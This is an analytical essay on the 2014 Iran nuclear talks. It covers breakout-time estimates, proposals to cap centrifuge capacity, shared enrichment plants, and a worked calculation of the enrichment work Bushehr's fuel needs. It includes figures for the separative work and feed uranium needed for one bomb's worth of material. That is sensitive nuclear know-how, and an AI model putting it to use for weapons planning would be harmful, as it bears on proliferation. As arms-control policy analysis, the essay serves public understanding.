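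The three-day estimate holds only if the machines are ready and there is enough uranium to feed them. Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks for engineers to reconnect the cascades, which is longer than the enrichment itself would take. Their figure of 1,500 SWU is for a hasty operation that leaves as much U-235 in the waste as natural uranium contains. Enriching this way uses about 920 kilograms of 3.4 percent uranium per bomb. Iran's stock in May 2014 was enough for six bombs. A plant that fuelled Bushehr would, in normal operation, produce enough feed for another bomb about every twelve days.

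Without a stock of low-enriched uranium, Iran would have to start from natural uranium, which takes roughly 5,000 SWU per bomb. (The standard formula gives about 4,700 if the waste contains 0.4 percent U-235 and 5,400 if it contains 0.3 percent.) A plant of 190,000 SWU a year could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in under ten days, or for about 38 bombs in a year. The table gives the same calculation for other plants, again leaving out the time to reconnect the machines.

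| Plant | SWU a year | One bomb from 3.4 percent uranium | One bomb from natural uranium | Bombs a year from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 IR-1s | 1,050 to 1,500 | 12 to 17 months | 3 to 5 years | fewer than 1 |
| Iran's working IR-1s, 2014 | 7,000 to 10,000 | 8 to 11 weeks | 6 to 9 months | 1 to 2 |
| Plant for Bushehr, by Glaser and colleagues' estimate | 100,000 | 5 to 6 days | 18 days | 20 |
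| Khamenei's figure | 190,000 | 3 days | 10 days | 38 |

Officials' statements from 2014 mostly fit these numbers. In April Kerry told senators that Iran's breakout time was about two months, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014). Glaser and colleagues estimate two months if Iran switched on all its installed IR-1s, and three to four months with only the working ones. The Arms Control Association's estimate of two to three months for the working machines starting from natural uranium is too short. They would take about that long starting from low-enriched uranium.

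In Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), a former senior State Department official ruled out 30,000 centrifuges because they would cut breakout time to "weeks or days". But with IR-1s, breakout would take about three or four weeks. Iran would need a better machine, such as the IR-2m, to cut it to days.

### How long is long enough

Governments can calculate the breakout time for a plant of any size, but they must separately judge how much time they need to respond. Einhorn estimated this by listing the steps that would follow the first sign of cheating. Inspectors or intelligence agencies would have to clear up ambiguous evidence, and the governments would have to agree on what it meant. They would press Iran privately, go to the IAEA's board and the Security Council, impose sanctions, and use force only if all that failed. He thought a year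 would be ample and that six months, or perhaps less, might be enough. The official quoted by Common Dreams had heard figures from under six months to two years, and attributed the choice largely to political pressure.

Menendez told Kerry that a breakout time of six to twelve months was too short. He said every round of sanctions had needed at least six months to become enforceable and longer to enforce, so a president facing a breakout would have to choose between war and a nuclear-armed Iran. Kerry replied that sanctions would not make the difference by then, and that the United States would probably respond at once. Kerry's reply weakens the case for a full year, because a government that means to bomb the plant immediately doesn't need twelve months. Einhorn answers in the Brookings paper that other countries would be more likely to accept the use of force if Washington had tried everything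 else first, which takes time.

Critics also questioned whether one bomb's worth of material was the right thing to measure. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that it is not a real threshold, because Iran would have to test a device before anyone believed in it and so would need material for more than one. Kerry himself said that breakout meant only having the material, not a warhead or a means of delivery. This is a good objection to arguing over whether 4,000 or 6,000 IR-1s is safe, but it matters much less at 190,000 SWU. If Iran would not risk a breakout for fewer than five bombs, producing the material from natural uranium would take five years at 5,000 SWU a year and seven weeks at 190,000.

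### A plant for one reactor breaks the limit

Dividing the enrichment work needed for one bomb by the desired breakout time gives a cap on the plant's capacity. If governments want a year's warning and Iran keeps no usable stock of enriched uranium, the cap is 5,000 SWU a year, under 3 percent of what Khamenei said the country needed. That is the output of between 5,000 and about 7,000 IR-1 centrifuges, a range that includes the 5,060 Iran accepted in 2015. If Iran keeps enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, the cap drops to 1,500 SWU a year. The six powers' reported demand for a limit of 1,500 IR-1s is about what a cautious negotiator would ask for on that assumption. The 10,000 SWU that Khamenei complained about corresponds to a breakout time of six months from natural uranium, the shortest under discussion.

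Negotiators could therefore let Iran keep more centrifuges if it held less enriched uranium. David Albright, who headed the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, had worked out several such combinations with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, and Einhorn's Brookings paper lists them. Six thousand IR-1s with about 1,500 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent would give a breakout time of about six months. The same machines with only 500 kilograms, and natural uranium for the rest, would give twelve. Global Issues' *Resolving Key Nuclear Issue Turns on Iran-Russia Deal* (2014) reports Albright's estimate that if Iran kept no stock at all, breakout would take nearly a year even with its 10,000 working machines. Zarif had offered something close to keeping no stock, with Iran converting each batch of low-enriched uranium to oxide powder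 straight away for use in Bushehr's fuel. On Albright's numbers, then, a one-year breakout time did not by itself require the deep cut in centrifuges that the six powers wanted and Albright himself supported.

But the trade works only for small plants. Removing the whole stock raises the work needed for a bomb from 1,500 to 5,000 SWU, so it can lengthen breakout time by a factor of a little over three. At 190,000 SWU, breakout would take ten days instead of three. Extending that to a year would require another factor of 38, with no stock left to trade. Better centrifuges would not help, because breakout time depends on the plant's total SWU. Albright's longer estimate raises the one-year cap to at most 10,000 SWU, about a twentieth of Khamenei's figure.

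The conflict would remain even if Iran had exaggerated its needs. Glaser and colleagues' lower estimate for Bushehr, 100,000 SWU, is twenty times the one-year cap. Even the research reactors Iran had announced would exceed the cap if Iran built them all, because they would need more than 5,000 SWU. In 2014 the six powers could say that a small programme satisfied both Iran's needs and their own security, because Iran's needs were then small. Once Iran had a real use for home-made power-reactor fuel, a limit based on need and a limit based on breakout time would differ by a factor of twenty or more, and the interim agreement did not say which should prevail.

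### What Iran could say in reply

Iran objected on legal grounds that the demand for cuts went beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is correct, because the treaty sets no ceiling on separative work. However, Iran had agreed in 2013 to accept limits for a period and to be treated like any other member of the treaty only afterwards. Einhorn reads this as an implicit admission that special rules would apply in the meantime. The objection is therefore weak against a temporary cap, though it would be strong against a permanent one.

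Iran could also point to other countries' plants. A plant of 100,000 SWU, very small by commercial standards, could make enough material for tens of bombs a year, according to Glaser and colleagues. If short breakout times were intolerable in themselves, nobody could run a commercial enrichment plant. Glaser and colleagues accept this and say that national centrifuge plants pose this danger everywhere. But their survey of who owns such plants weakens the comparison. Only three countries without nuclear weapons, Brazil, Iran and Japan, ran enrichment plants of their own. Germany and the Netherlands had put theirs into Urenco, which they share with the United Kingdom.

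The six powers had to rely on Iran's record, rather than on arithmetic, to justify treating it differently. Sherman spoke in October of a "thick cloud of doubt" left by past treaty violations and secret weapons work, according to Reuters (2014). The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005, and Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. Iranian officials answered that they had hidden the plants for fear of attack and that the evidence of weapons work was forged. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 and had not decided to restart it. Iran's record is a sound reason for caution, but it is little help in determining the right number of SWU, and it should carry less weight if Iran complies for long enough.

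The most practical reply was that inspectors would notice a breakout. Iranian officials often cited the IAEA's repeated finding that no declared material had gone missing, and the other side did not really dispute it. Einhorn thought inspectors would almost surely detect a breakout at a declared plant, probably soon after it began. The Arms Control Association expected them to detect it within days. American intelligence judged in 2007, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably use secret sites to make bomb material, in which case a cap on Natanz would restrict the less likely route.

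Inspection can guard against a surprise breakout at Natanz, but it can't give governments more time to respond. If Iran had 5,000 SWU of capacity and no stock of low-enriched uranium, an alarm raised in the first week would leave governments more than eleven months. With 190,000 SWU, the same alarm would leave a few days, plus the time Iran needed to reconnect its centrifuges. If Iran also had low-enriched uranium, the enrichment itself could be finished within that first week. The Guardian's *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (2014) also raises the problem of false alarms. Monitoring can break down for innocent reasons, such as a misunderstanding or a dispute over procedure. With a large plant, any such failure could look like the start of a breakout, and governments would have to decide within days whether to treat it as one.

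## The middle position: let capacity grow when the need is real

In the spring and summer of 2014, several independent experts looked for a compromise between 190,000 SWU and a cap of a few thousand. They accepted that Iran might one day need a large enrichment plant, but saw no reason for it to run one until it did. Khamenei had left room for such a delay by saying the need might be more than five years away. The proposals differed on how far Iran could prepare in the meantime and on what would show that the need was real.

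### The Princeton plan

Alexander Glaser, Zia Mian, Frank von Hippel and Hossein Mousavian published the most detailed version online on 9 June 2014. The first three were long-standing members of Princeton's programme on science and global security, and Mousavian was a former Iranian negotiator. They assumed that Iran might want to fuel Bushehr itself by 2021, when the Russian fuel contract would end, and worked backwards from that date.

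For the first five years Iran would keep its operating capacity at about the 2014 level and leave its idle IR-1s switched off. It would gradually replace the working IR-1s with IR-2ms. The 1,000 IR-2ms already installed would be more than enough to fuel the Arak reactor after its conversion, and at most another 1,000 would supply four new research reactors if Iran managed to build them. Two thousand IR-2ms do about as much work as 10,000 IR-1s, so Iran would modernise its plant without adding capacity.

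Meanwhile Iran would develop a better centrifuge for the 2020s. It needed one anyway, because the halls at Natanz hold 50,000 machines and fueling Bushehr would take at least 100,000 IR-1s. Ten thousand centrifuges would be enough if each did 10 SWU a year. Salehi had said in February that engineers would test gradually, from one machine up to a cascade of 164, which would have to run for probably two years before mass production. Iran would lose little by waiting, since it had no better centrifuge ready for industrial use.

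Once Iran had chosen a design, it could start making parts for perhaps 10,000 centrifuges and keep them in a central store under IAEA supervision. Until at least 2019, it would assemble only the machines it needed for testing and would not prepare the piping for new cascades. Glaser and colleagues estimate that if Iran seized the parts, inspectors would notice quickly, and Iran would then need at least six months to get 1,000 centrifuges running. They conclude that storing the parts would not significantly shorten the time Iran needed to make a first bomb.

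That is right for the plant they had in mind, but not for a smaller one. A plant of 10,000 SWU a year with no enriched stock needs about six months to make material for a bomb, so the new machines would come too late to help. A plant of 5,000 SWU a year would need a year, but if 1,000 machines of 10 SWU a year each were added after six months, the total time would fall to about eight months. The stored parts would therefore matter more under a tighter cap on working centrifuges.

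Three days after the plan appeared, David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security disputed its main assumption, that 2021 was a deadline. *Comments on the Princeton Group's Proposal on Iran* (2014) argued that Russia or another supplier could go on fuelling Bushehr. Meeting the deadline would mean making 3,000 to 4,000 IR-2m centrifuges a year, or half as many of a machine twice as powerful. Inspectors would find it hard to be sure that an industry of that size was not also supplying a secret plant, and a secret plant would be easier to hide if it used more powerful machines.

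The institute liked the part of the plan that replaced IR-1s with IR-2ms, provided that the new machines totalled no more than 3,000 to 4,000 SWU a year, because it would let Iran scrap the old ones and present a cut as an improvement. It also wrote that the proposal would be valuable if Iran had to wait 15 to 20 years before making more centrifuges. So even a severe critic could accept growth, but much later than the Princeton group proposed.

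### Other conditions for growth

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wanted Iran to wait and to prove a need before expanding enrichment. In The National Interest's *A Solution for the Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Puzzle* (2014), he proposed holding Iran's capacity at or below its level at the time for six to ten years. Iran could have more in the later years if it satisfied the IAEA that any past weapons experiments had stopped and showed that it could not get fuel abroad. It would leave its better centrifuges unassembled until there was a "demonstrable need for commercial-scale enrichment".

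Kimball also wanted the six powers to guarantee Iran's fuel supply, perhaps by delivering fuel for Bushehr before the Russian contract ended. If the guarantee worked, Iran could not meet the second condition, so its capacity would not grow while the agreement lasted. The proposal is best understood as insurance against a fuel cut-off, because Iran would keep the means to expand enrichment and its suppliers would have a reason to keep delivering.

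In *Revisiting Enrichment for Bushehr* (2014), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that Iran might start at about 10,000 SWU a year and ship the enriched uranium to TVEL, the Russian company that makes Bushehr's fuel. The agreement would permit enrichment only for a stated amount of fuel for named reactors. Iran could add centrifuges as it answered the IAEA's questions about past weapons work, dealt with concerns about the Arak reactor and gave inspectors more access than the standard rules require. Russia would lose some business, and Iran and the powers would have to compensate it.

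This would have given Iran's existing centrifuges something to do at once. They could supply about a tenth of Bushehr's fuel, based on the Princeton group's estimate that the reactor needed 100,000 SWU. Under Hibbs's proposal, Iran would always have a use for more capacity than it was allowed, and the limit would depend on how much the six powers trusted it. Hibbs knew that this conflicted with the breakout calculation, but pointed out that countries seeking a bomb had mostly worked in secret rather than diverting material from plants under inspection. That is a reason to put openness first, but it doesn't address the risk from a plant that could make bomb material within days of Iran deciding to expel the inspectors.

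Crisis Group had warned against defining practical needs, but its own plan of May 2014 used both need and breakout time. It proposed a "contingency" programme that was small enough for other countries to stop a breakout, but that Iran could enlarge if suppliers denied it fuel. Capacity would be at most 6,400 SWU a year for one or two years, 9,600 for the next five to seven, and 19,200 for a final eight to ten. If Iran kept no usable stock of enriched uranium, these caps would give breakout times of about nine, six and three months. The six powers would guarantee fuel for Iran's reactors and agree to sell Iran two more power plants.

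Even the last cap is only about a fifth of what Bushehr would need. If Russia stopped supplying fuel, Iran would have to build most of the capacity itself. At the Princeton group's rate of 1,000 machines every six months, assembling 10,000 would take five years, though several teams working at once could do it faster. In August, after Khamenei's speech, Crisis Group proposed that Russia give Iran a five-year reserve of fuel for Bushehr, which would roughly cover the time needed to assemble the machines.

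The August version was otherwise harder on Iran. The first cap fell to between 4,500 and 5,400 SWU, because Crisis Group judged that the six powers had less political room than in May. Iran could return to 9,400 SWU by 2021 but would stay there until between 2026 and 2031. Towards the end it could make, but not install, advanced centrifuges with a combined capacity of up to 9,000 SWU. Crisis Group worked out this formula with the Arms Control Association, where Davenport's *A Win-Win Formula for Defining Iran's Uranium-Enrichment Capacity* (2014) presented it as a set of options for the negotiators. Einhorn published similar recommendations in August, according to *Potential Solutions for an Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Wilson, Marx and Loehrke, 2014).

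### Whether Tehran would wait

Writing for IPS on 12 July, Gareth Porter read Khamenei's speech as a sign that Iran would accept a delay. He argued that Iran was preparing to hold its capacity at roughly the present level for some years and then settle for a much smaller increase than 190,000 SWU implied. He noted that an American official had ruled out industrial-scale enrichment during the agreement but had said that what Iran did afterwards would be its own choice. The two sides might therefore settle the dispute by agreeing on an end date. Porter also suggested reviewing Iran's capacity shortly before the Russian contract ended, when Iran could point to several years without a stockpile.

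Zarif soon gave this reading some support. In an NBC interview that aired on 13 July, transcribed in The Iran Primer's *Part II*, he said that one option was a freeze, because "you don't need this capacity tomorrow", a point he credited to Khamenei. The next day he set out the offer to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. According to the opening of Sanger's article, which Energy Bulletin reposted, Iran would keep its enrichment capacity at current levels for several years if other countries afterwards treated it like any nation with a peaceful nuclear programme. In return, Iran wanted sanctions relief in steps.

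IPS's *Zarif and Kerry Signal Momentum on Nuclear Pact* (2014) reports that Iran, besides converting its enriched uranium to oxide, would promise not to build a plant for turning it back into gas while the agreement lasted. Zarif said this would lengthen breakout time to more than a year, which American officials doubted. He said of the fuel for Bushehr, "we don't have to kill ourselves for it. We have time." A diplomat told the *Wall Street Journal* that the proposed ceiling was 9,400 centrifuges, about the number then running. Since Iran could not yet make fuel assemblies, the oxide would probably have gone to Russia for some years, as Global Issues had inferred from Zarif's earlier account of the plan. In practice, that would have come close to Hibbs's arrangement.

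Zarif did not say how long the freeze would last, but Crisis Group heard three to seven years, and an Iranian official linked the dates to the country's presidential elections. A former Iranian official told Crisis Group that during the freeze Iran would not dismantle any installed machines and would keep installing new ones without running them. The Princeton plan allowed Iran only to store centrifuge parts, which would take much longer to put into operation than installed machines.

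The six powers thought Iran was offering them what the interim agreement already provided. A European diplomat told Crisis Group that if Iran wanted sanctions rolled back, it had to roll back its centrifuges. Iranians replied that they had 22,000 to 24,000 SWU installed, so they were already giving up more than half by accepting a ceiling of 9,400. But the idle machines had never produced anything, and leaving them off would not lengthen the breakout time of the working ones.

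Kerry treated the 190,000 figure calmly, calling it "a long-term perception" of the power plants Iran had in mind, though he insisted that 19,000 centrifuges were too many. Porter concluded on 17 July that the two sides were close to a freeze at about 10,000 machines and mainly had to agree on how long it would last. This was too optimistic, because Crisis Group reported in August that the six powers still wanted to limit Iran to about 1,500 SWU for at least two decades. Zarif's offer shows that Iran would wait for its industrial plant, but not that it would accept a deep cut first or wait as long as the powers wanted.

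In November 2014, Mousavian was still describing Iran's position in similar terms. He wrote in Al-Monitor's *7 reasons not to worry about Iran's enrichment capacity* that Tehran would match its centrifuges to its practical needs "for a number of years", and named fuel for Bushehr in 2021 as the main need. That would allow a small programme at first and a very large one seven years later. Crisis Group found the same pattern, a low ceiling and then a rapid increase, in a proposal Rouhani and Zarif's team made to the Europeans in 2005.

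### Who would decide that the need was real

Any plan to let capacity grow with need requires someone to decide when the need exists. The table shows what each proposal provides.

| Proposal | Capacity before expansion (SWU a year) | What would allow growth | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues, June | 7,000 to 10,000 | Iran's choice to fuel Bushehr itself from 2021 | Iran, in effect |
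| Kimball, July | At or below the 2014 level | Answers on past weapons work, and proof that Iran cannot buy fuel | The IAEA on past work, nobody named on fuel |
| Hibbs, July | About 10,000 | Cooperation with inspectors and the six powers | The six powers |
| Crisis Group, May | 6,400 | Completion of each phase | A committee of nine |
| Crisis Group, August | 4,500 to 5,400 | IAEA findings, then a new power reactor | The IAEA, for the first increase |

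The Princeton group wrote that Iran would not deploy its advanced machines "until needed", but also that it would need them if it decided not to renew the Russian contract. Iran could thus create the need by letting the contract lapse. *Ferenc on a 2-Stage Iran Deal* (Dalnoki-Veress 2014), a sympathetic assessment from the Monterey Institute, describes Iran installing the centrifuges "once the legitimate need arises", but also doesn't specify who would judge whether the need was legitimate. This gap is serious because the six powers and Iran already disagreed about whether wanting to replace Russian fuel was a need at all.

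Kimball's test is harder for Iran to manipulate, but it gives the suppliers a good deal of power. Russia sold Bushehr's fuel and was also one of the six powers. If it delayed a shipment over a price or a political quarrel, Iran would call that a denial of fuel, while Russia would probably call it a commercial dispute. A third party would have to decide which description was right.

Crisis Group came closest to providing such a judge. It proposed an oversight committee with three members chosen by Iran, three by the six powers, and three neutral members chosen by the first six. If each side's members voted together, the neutral three would cast the deciding votes. The committee would decide whether each phase was complete and could hear complaints from either side. Crisis Group listed delays in shipping nuclear fuel to Iran as an example of a clear violation, so the committee could have ruled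 on a fuel cut-off. But Crisis Group found both sides reluctant to hand control to an independent body, and the committee could pass unresolved disputes back to the two sides' foreign ministers.

The IAEA was a more acceptable judge, but its inspectors would be judging whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material and answered questions about past weapons work, not how much enrichment it needed. A favourable finding would make a large plant less alarming but no more necessary. Under Hibbs's plan and the first increases in Crisis Group's, Iran would earn centrifuges by good behaviour, and its fuel requirement would mainly explain why it wanted them.

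A finished power reactor is much better evidence of need. Inspectors can see it, it is expensive to build for show, and anyone can estimate how much fuel it will use. In August Crisis Group tied large-scale enrichment to a new plant that Iran and the six powers would build together, a project that would typically take about fifteen years. But Iran already had a reactor at Bushehr, and Crisis Group's formula worked only if Iran agreed to run it on Russian fuel for the rest of its life. Iran would then have given up the need on which it had based the 190,000 SWU figure.

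### Shared ownership of the large plant

By Glaser and colleagues' own estimate, a plant big enough to fuel Bushehr could make material for tens of bombs a year, and building it later would not change that. A delay would give inspectors time to build up a record and governments time to improve relations, which might make the plant tolerable. If neither happened, the same dispute would return, and Iran would have better centrifuges. Critics later raised the same objection to the timetable adopted in 2015.

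The Princeton group proposed using the delay to replace national plants with multinational ones. They wanted Iran, the six powers and others in the region to start designing a shared plant in 2015. The IAEA had already convened experts on the idea in 2004, one of them Iranian, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had told the United Nations in 2005 that Iran was willing to take part. One possible rule was that no country could both make the centrifuges and host the plant. France, the United Kingdom and the United States already had commercial plants whose operators used centrifuges without access to the technology inside.

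Under that rule, Iran would have had to give up something it valued. If it hosted the plant, it would depend on foreign centrifuges after spending decades developing its own. If it supplied the centrifuges, the plant would be in another country, which could withhold the fuel, as had already happened to Iran with Eurodif. Al-Monitor's *Princeton experts propose possible solution on Iran centrifuges* (2014) identified the location as a likely problem for this plan.

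Shared ownership also wouldn't lengthen breakout time if the plant is in Iran. Foreign staff would notice a seizure at once and Iran would offend every partner, but the centrifuges would work just as fast. Dalnoki-Veress therefore discussed a more drastic safeguard, which Geoffrey Forden and John Thompson, both formerly of MIT, had proposed years earlier. An extra circuit would wreck the centrifuges on command, and sensors could trigger it if enrichment rose too high. He admitted that a mistake could be very costly. He also wanted Iran to promise by treaty not to enrich anywhere else, so that any other enrichment plant would be a violation as soon as anyone found it.

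According to Crisis Group, Iran proposed a joint enrichment plant during the 2014 talks, but the six powers seemed unwilling to accept it. A plant big enough to cover its costs would have required a huge expansion of the programme they were trying to shrink. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that if the partners never agreed on a plant, Iran would still have its advanced centrifuges, with no further agreement to stop it from installing them.

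A year later Glaser, Mian and von Hippel offered a simpler version, summarised in Princeton University's *After the deal* (2015). Iran's neighbours and one or more of the six powers would buy a share of Natanz before the main limits began to expire. All six already had expertise in enrichment, so giving them full access to the plant would not spread the technology. Middle Eastern countries could add a regional inspectorate, as Argentina and Brazil had done. Sharing Natanz would avoid the long argument over where to build a new plant, but it would leave Iran's centrifuges on Iranian soil.

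## How much enrichment the Bushehr reactor needs

Most of the compromise proposals of 2014 relied on an estimate of the separative work needed to fuel Bushehr for a year, and the estimates differed by a factor of almost two. The Princeton group and Mark Hibbs put it at about 100,000 SWU. The Iranian writers at NuclearEnergy.ir put it at 190,738, and according to The Iran Primer, that figure excluded the 10 percent of material they expected to waste. Adding the waste brings the total to about 210,000. Separative work has a standard formula, so the gap must come from the numbers each side put into it.

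### The formula

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, called the feed, and splits it into enriched uranium, the product, and depleted uranium, the tails. Let F, P and T be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let f, p and t be the share of U-235 in each, written as a fraction. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium or U-235, so the amount of product fixes the other two amounts:

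F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

T = F − P

The separative work, in SWU, is then

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V is the "value function". For a batch in which the share of U-235 is x,

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the batch gets closer to being pure U-235 or pure U-238, so it measures how well sorted the batch is. Separative work is the value of the two batches that leave the plant minus the value of the one that went in.

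### One year's fuel, worked through

Glaser and colleagues assumed that Bushehr uses 27 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, citing Iran's atomic energy organisation as their source on the fuel. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent U-235. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.4 percent in the tails, as the Princeton group assumed in calculating the needs of research reactors, the feed is 27 × (0.035 − 0.004) / (0.00711 − 0.004), or about 269 tonnes a year, and the tails are 242 tonnes.

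| Batch | Uranium (kg) | Share of U-235 | V | Uranium × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27,000 | 0.035 | 3.0846 | 83,284 |
| Tails | 242,132 | 0.004 | 5.4733 | 1,325,263 |
| Feed | 269,132 | 0.00711 | 4.8689 | 1,310,372 |

Adding the product and the tails and subtracting the feed gives about 98,200 SWU, which the Princeton group rounded to 100,000. For the same weight of fuel, a different tails assay or fuel enrichment gives a very different result.

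| Fuel a year | Tails assay | Natural uranium needed (tonnes) | SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 269 | 98,000 |
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.3 percent | 210 | 117,000 |
| 27 tonnes at 3.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 174 | 146,000 |
| 27 tonnes at 4.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 227 | 208,000 |

Anyone who wanted to justify 190,000 SWU for this one reactor could therefore do so without making a mathematical error. Halving the tails assay increases the total by almost half, and raising the enrichment from 3.5 to 4.5 percent adds another 42 percent.

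### What the tails assay buys

The operator of the enrichment plant chooses the tails assay by weighing the cost of uranium against the cost of enrichment. The reactor doesn't affect this choice, because the tails are not used in its fuel. A plant that leaves less U-235 in its waste needs less natural uranium to make the same fuel, but has to do more enrichment work. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a physicist's guide from May 2026, gives the usual range as 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Natanz was above that range when Iran and the six powers began negotiating a final agreement. Glaser and colleagues infer a tails assay of about 0.45 percent from its production over the winter of 2013–14.

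Iran had little uranium, which was a legitimate reason to plan for a lower figure. Olli Heinonen, a former chief inspector of the IAEA, gave the numbers in a Belfer Center commentary of September 2014, using data that Iran had supplied for the Red Book, an international survey. Iran's mines and mills produced about 70 tonnes a year, and its two main deposits held about 1,000 recoverable tonnes. A country with so little uranium, and under sanctions, might well use extra centrifuge work to get more fuel from its ore.

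With the centrifuges Iran had in 2014, though, lowering the tails assay would have been very uneconomical. Going from 0.4 to 0.2 percent saves 95 tonnes of natural uranium a year, worth about $6 million at the market price Heinonen quotes, but requires an extra 48,000 SWU. That is the yearly output of between 48,000 and 69,000 IR-1s, and the two halls at Natanz can hold 50,000 machines. Iran would have had to fill Natanz, and perhaps start a second plant, for that saving. A low tails assay made sense only if Iran had much better centrifuges, or if nobody would sell it uranium at any price.

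### What goes into the reactor each year

The weight and enrichment of the fuel depend on the reactor, and there is better evidence for both than either side used in public. Bushehr is a VVER-1000, a standard Russian design with a core of 163 assemblies of uranium-oxide fuel. Operators shut it down once a year and replace about a third of the assemblies. *Introduction of In-Core Fuel Management for TNPS*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, describes refuelling at Tianwan, a Chinese power station with two reactors of this type. After the first few years, each reactor takes 48 or 49 fresh assemblies a year, with an average enrichment of about 3.92 percent.

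The weight of an assembly comes from Bushehr's safety report, which *رویکردی جدید به محاسبات فرسایش سوخت راکتور VVER-1000* (Khazaei, Mataji Kojouri and Zarei Binabaj, 2016) used to model the reactor's fuel. The full core holds about 70 tonnes of uranium, or roughly 432 kilograms per assembly, so 49 assemblies contain about 21 tonnes.

An independent calculation also gives about 21 tonnes of fuel a year. Bushehr produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Tianwan, a yearly cycle is equivalent to about 300 days at full power, and each kilogram of discharged fuel has produced about 43 megawatt-days of heat over its whole time in the core. With those figures, Bushehr would produce 900,000 megawatt-days of heat a year and use 20.9 tonnes of fuel. *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015) also gives 21 tonnes, taken from an IAEA computer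 model of the fuel cycle, and a requirement of 100,000 SWU.

Producing 21 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.92 percent takes about 91,000 SWU with tails of 0.4 percent, 108,000 with 0.3 percent and 135,000 with 0.2 percent. So 100,000 SWU was a good estimate for the reactor as operators normally run it. The Princeton group reached it by assuming somewhat too much fuel and somewhat too little enrichment, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The 27 tonnes may be the weight of the uranium oxide rather than of the uranium. The day after Khamenei's speech, TASS reported in *Bushehr NPP No. 1 reaches full capacity after fuel reload* that the reactor had just been loaded with 54 fuel assemblies. By the weights in the safety report, these would contain about 23 tonnes of uranium, or 26 tonnes of oxide.

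Other published enrichment levels are hard to compare because they describe different fuel. Yurman (2010), in *Iran's commercial reactor is not the problem*, gives 4.6 percent for the first load. That is too high, since the batches Khazaei and colleagues list for it range from 1.6 to 3.62 percent. A new reactor starts with less enriched fuel because none of its assemblies are partly used up yet. An old technical description of the VVER-1000, released by the CIA, lists 3.3 percent for replacement fuel that stays in the core for two years and 4.4 percent for fuel that stays for three. Richer fuel can stay in longer, so the operators need fewer tonnes each year.

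This limits how high the estimate can go. The reactor needs less fuel if the fuel is richer, but the case of 27 tonnes at 4.5 percent doesn't include that reduction. That fuel would contain 1,215 kilograms of U-235, about 46 percent more than the 830 kilograms in a normal year's fuel, and the reactor would have no use for the extra.

### How Iran probably reached 190,000

The Iran Primer's summary of the NuclearEnergy.ir calculation gives the total but not the enrichment level or tails assay behind it. Salehi's public statements provide enough information to calculate both. In a television interview reported in Tasnim's *Iran Needs 30 Tons of Enriched Uranium A Year*, he said that 190,000 SWU would supply the 30 tonnes of enriched uranium that Bushehr needed. In 2018 he said that the same 190,000 SWU would require 300 tonnes of uranium a year, according to IRNA (2018). Only fuel enriched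 to about 4.5 percent and a tails assay of about 0.29 percent fit these amounts of feed, product and separative work. The enrichment formula gives 190,400 SWU for those values.

This is an inference, because Salehi made the two statements years apart and may not have based them on the same calculation. The result is still plausible, since both values are ordinary for the nuclear industry and the total is within 0.2 percent of the Iranian writers' figure.

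If the reconstruction is right, the problem with Iran's number is the 30 tonnes of uranium, not an extreme tails assay. That is over 40 percent more uranium than a normal reload, at an enrichment that should have made the reload smaller. Even if Bushehr ran at full power all year without stopping to refuel, it would use only about 25 tonnes of the normal fuel.

One possible explanation is that officials confused the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants handle, with the weight of the uranium in it. About a third of the gas's weight is fluorine, so 30 tonnes of gas contain about 20 tonnes of uranium, very close to what Bushehr takes. If Salehi's 30 tonnes meant gas, and his officials put that weight into a formula meant for uranium alone, the correct answer would have been about 129,000 SWU. Specialists have also mixed up the two weights. In a footnote, Glaser and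 colleagues calculate that 9,400 IR-1s produced 2,511 SWU over 96 days. That is 1 SWU a year for each machine, which fits the weight of the gas produced, but they then give the output per machine as 0.7 SWU, which fits the weight of the uranium in the gas.

The figures Iran gave the Red Book also point to a lower enrichment requirement. They put Bushehr's needs at 160 tonnes of natural uranium a year, not 300. That uranium contains about 1,140 kilograms of U-235. Thirty tonnes of fuel at 4.5 percent contains 1,350 kilograms, so 160 tonnes would be too little to make it even if no U-235 were left in the tails. But it would cover a normal reload at a tails assay of about 0.22 percent, which would take roughly 127,000 SWU.

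### How high a reasonable estimate can go

The fuel Bushehr was using takes 91,000 to 135,000 SWU a year to produce at tails assays within the industry's usual range. Adding the Iranian writers' 10 percent allowance for waste raises this to between 100,000 and 148,000. Some allowance is fair, since a new fuel factory would spoil some of its material and an enrichment plant needs spare capacity for centrifuges that break. The estimate of 100,000 is at the bottom of the reasonable range, and 190,000 is more than a quarter above the top.

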